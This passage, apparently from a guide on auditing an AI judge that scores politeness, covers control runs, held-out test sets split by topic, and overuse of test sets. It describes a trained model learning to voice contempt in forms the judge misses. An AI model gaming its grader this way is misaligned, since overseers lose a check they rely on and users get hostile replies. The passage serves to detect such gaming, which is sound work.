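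If the number of hostile replies that pass the judge rises by the same amount in the control copy, the politeness score probably isn't responsible. The evidence that the score is responsible is strongest if the number rises only in the copy trained with it, and the same thing happens when the developer repeats the training from a different random start.

### Keeping new cases for testing

An audit produces labeled examples of what the judge missed, and a developer will want to use them to retrain the judge. The developer should first set some aside in a test set that neither the judge nor the model ever trains on, because a correct verdict on an example the judge has learned from doesn't show that it can recognise contempt elsewhere.

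The test set should contain different topics and forms of hostility from the training set, because a random split can make a judge look much better than it is. Srivastav and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each behaviour in answers about one topic. The classifiers were very accurate on new answers about that topic, but on a different topic their F1 fell below 15 out of 100 in several categories. The classifier for excessive caution, for example, was trained on answers about pizza and tested on answers about plants. The retrained toxicity classifier from 2023 was never tested this way.

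A test set also becomes less useful each time a developer consults it. A developer who tries twenty retrained judges and keeps the one with the best score may have picked one that happened to suit those examples. Part of the set should therefore stay unused until the developer has chosen a judge. After another round of training against that judge, people will have to label new replies, because the model may now express contempt differently.
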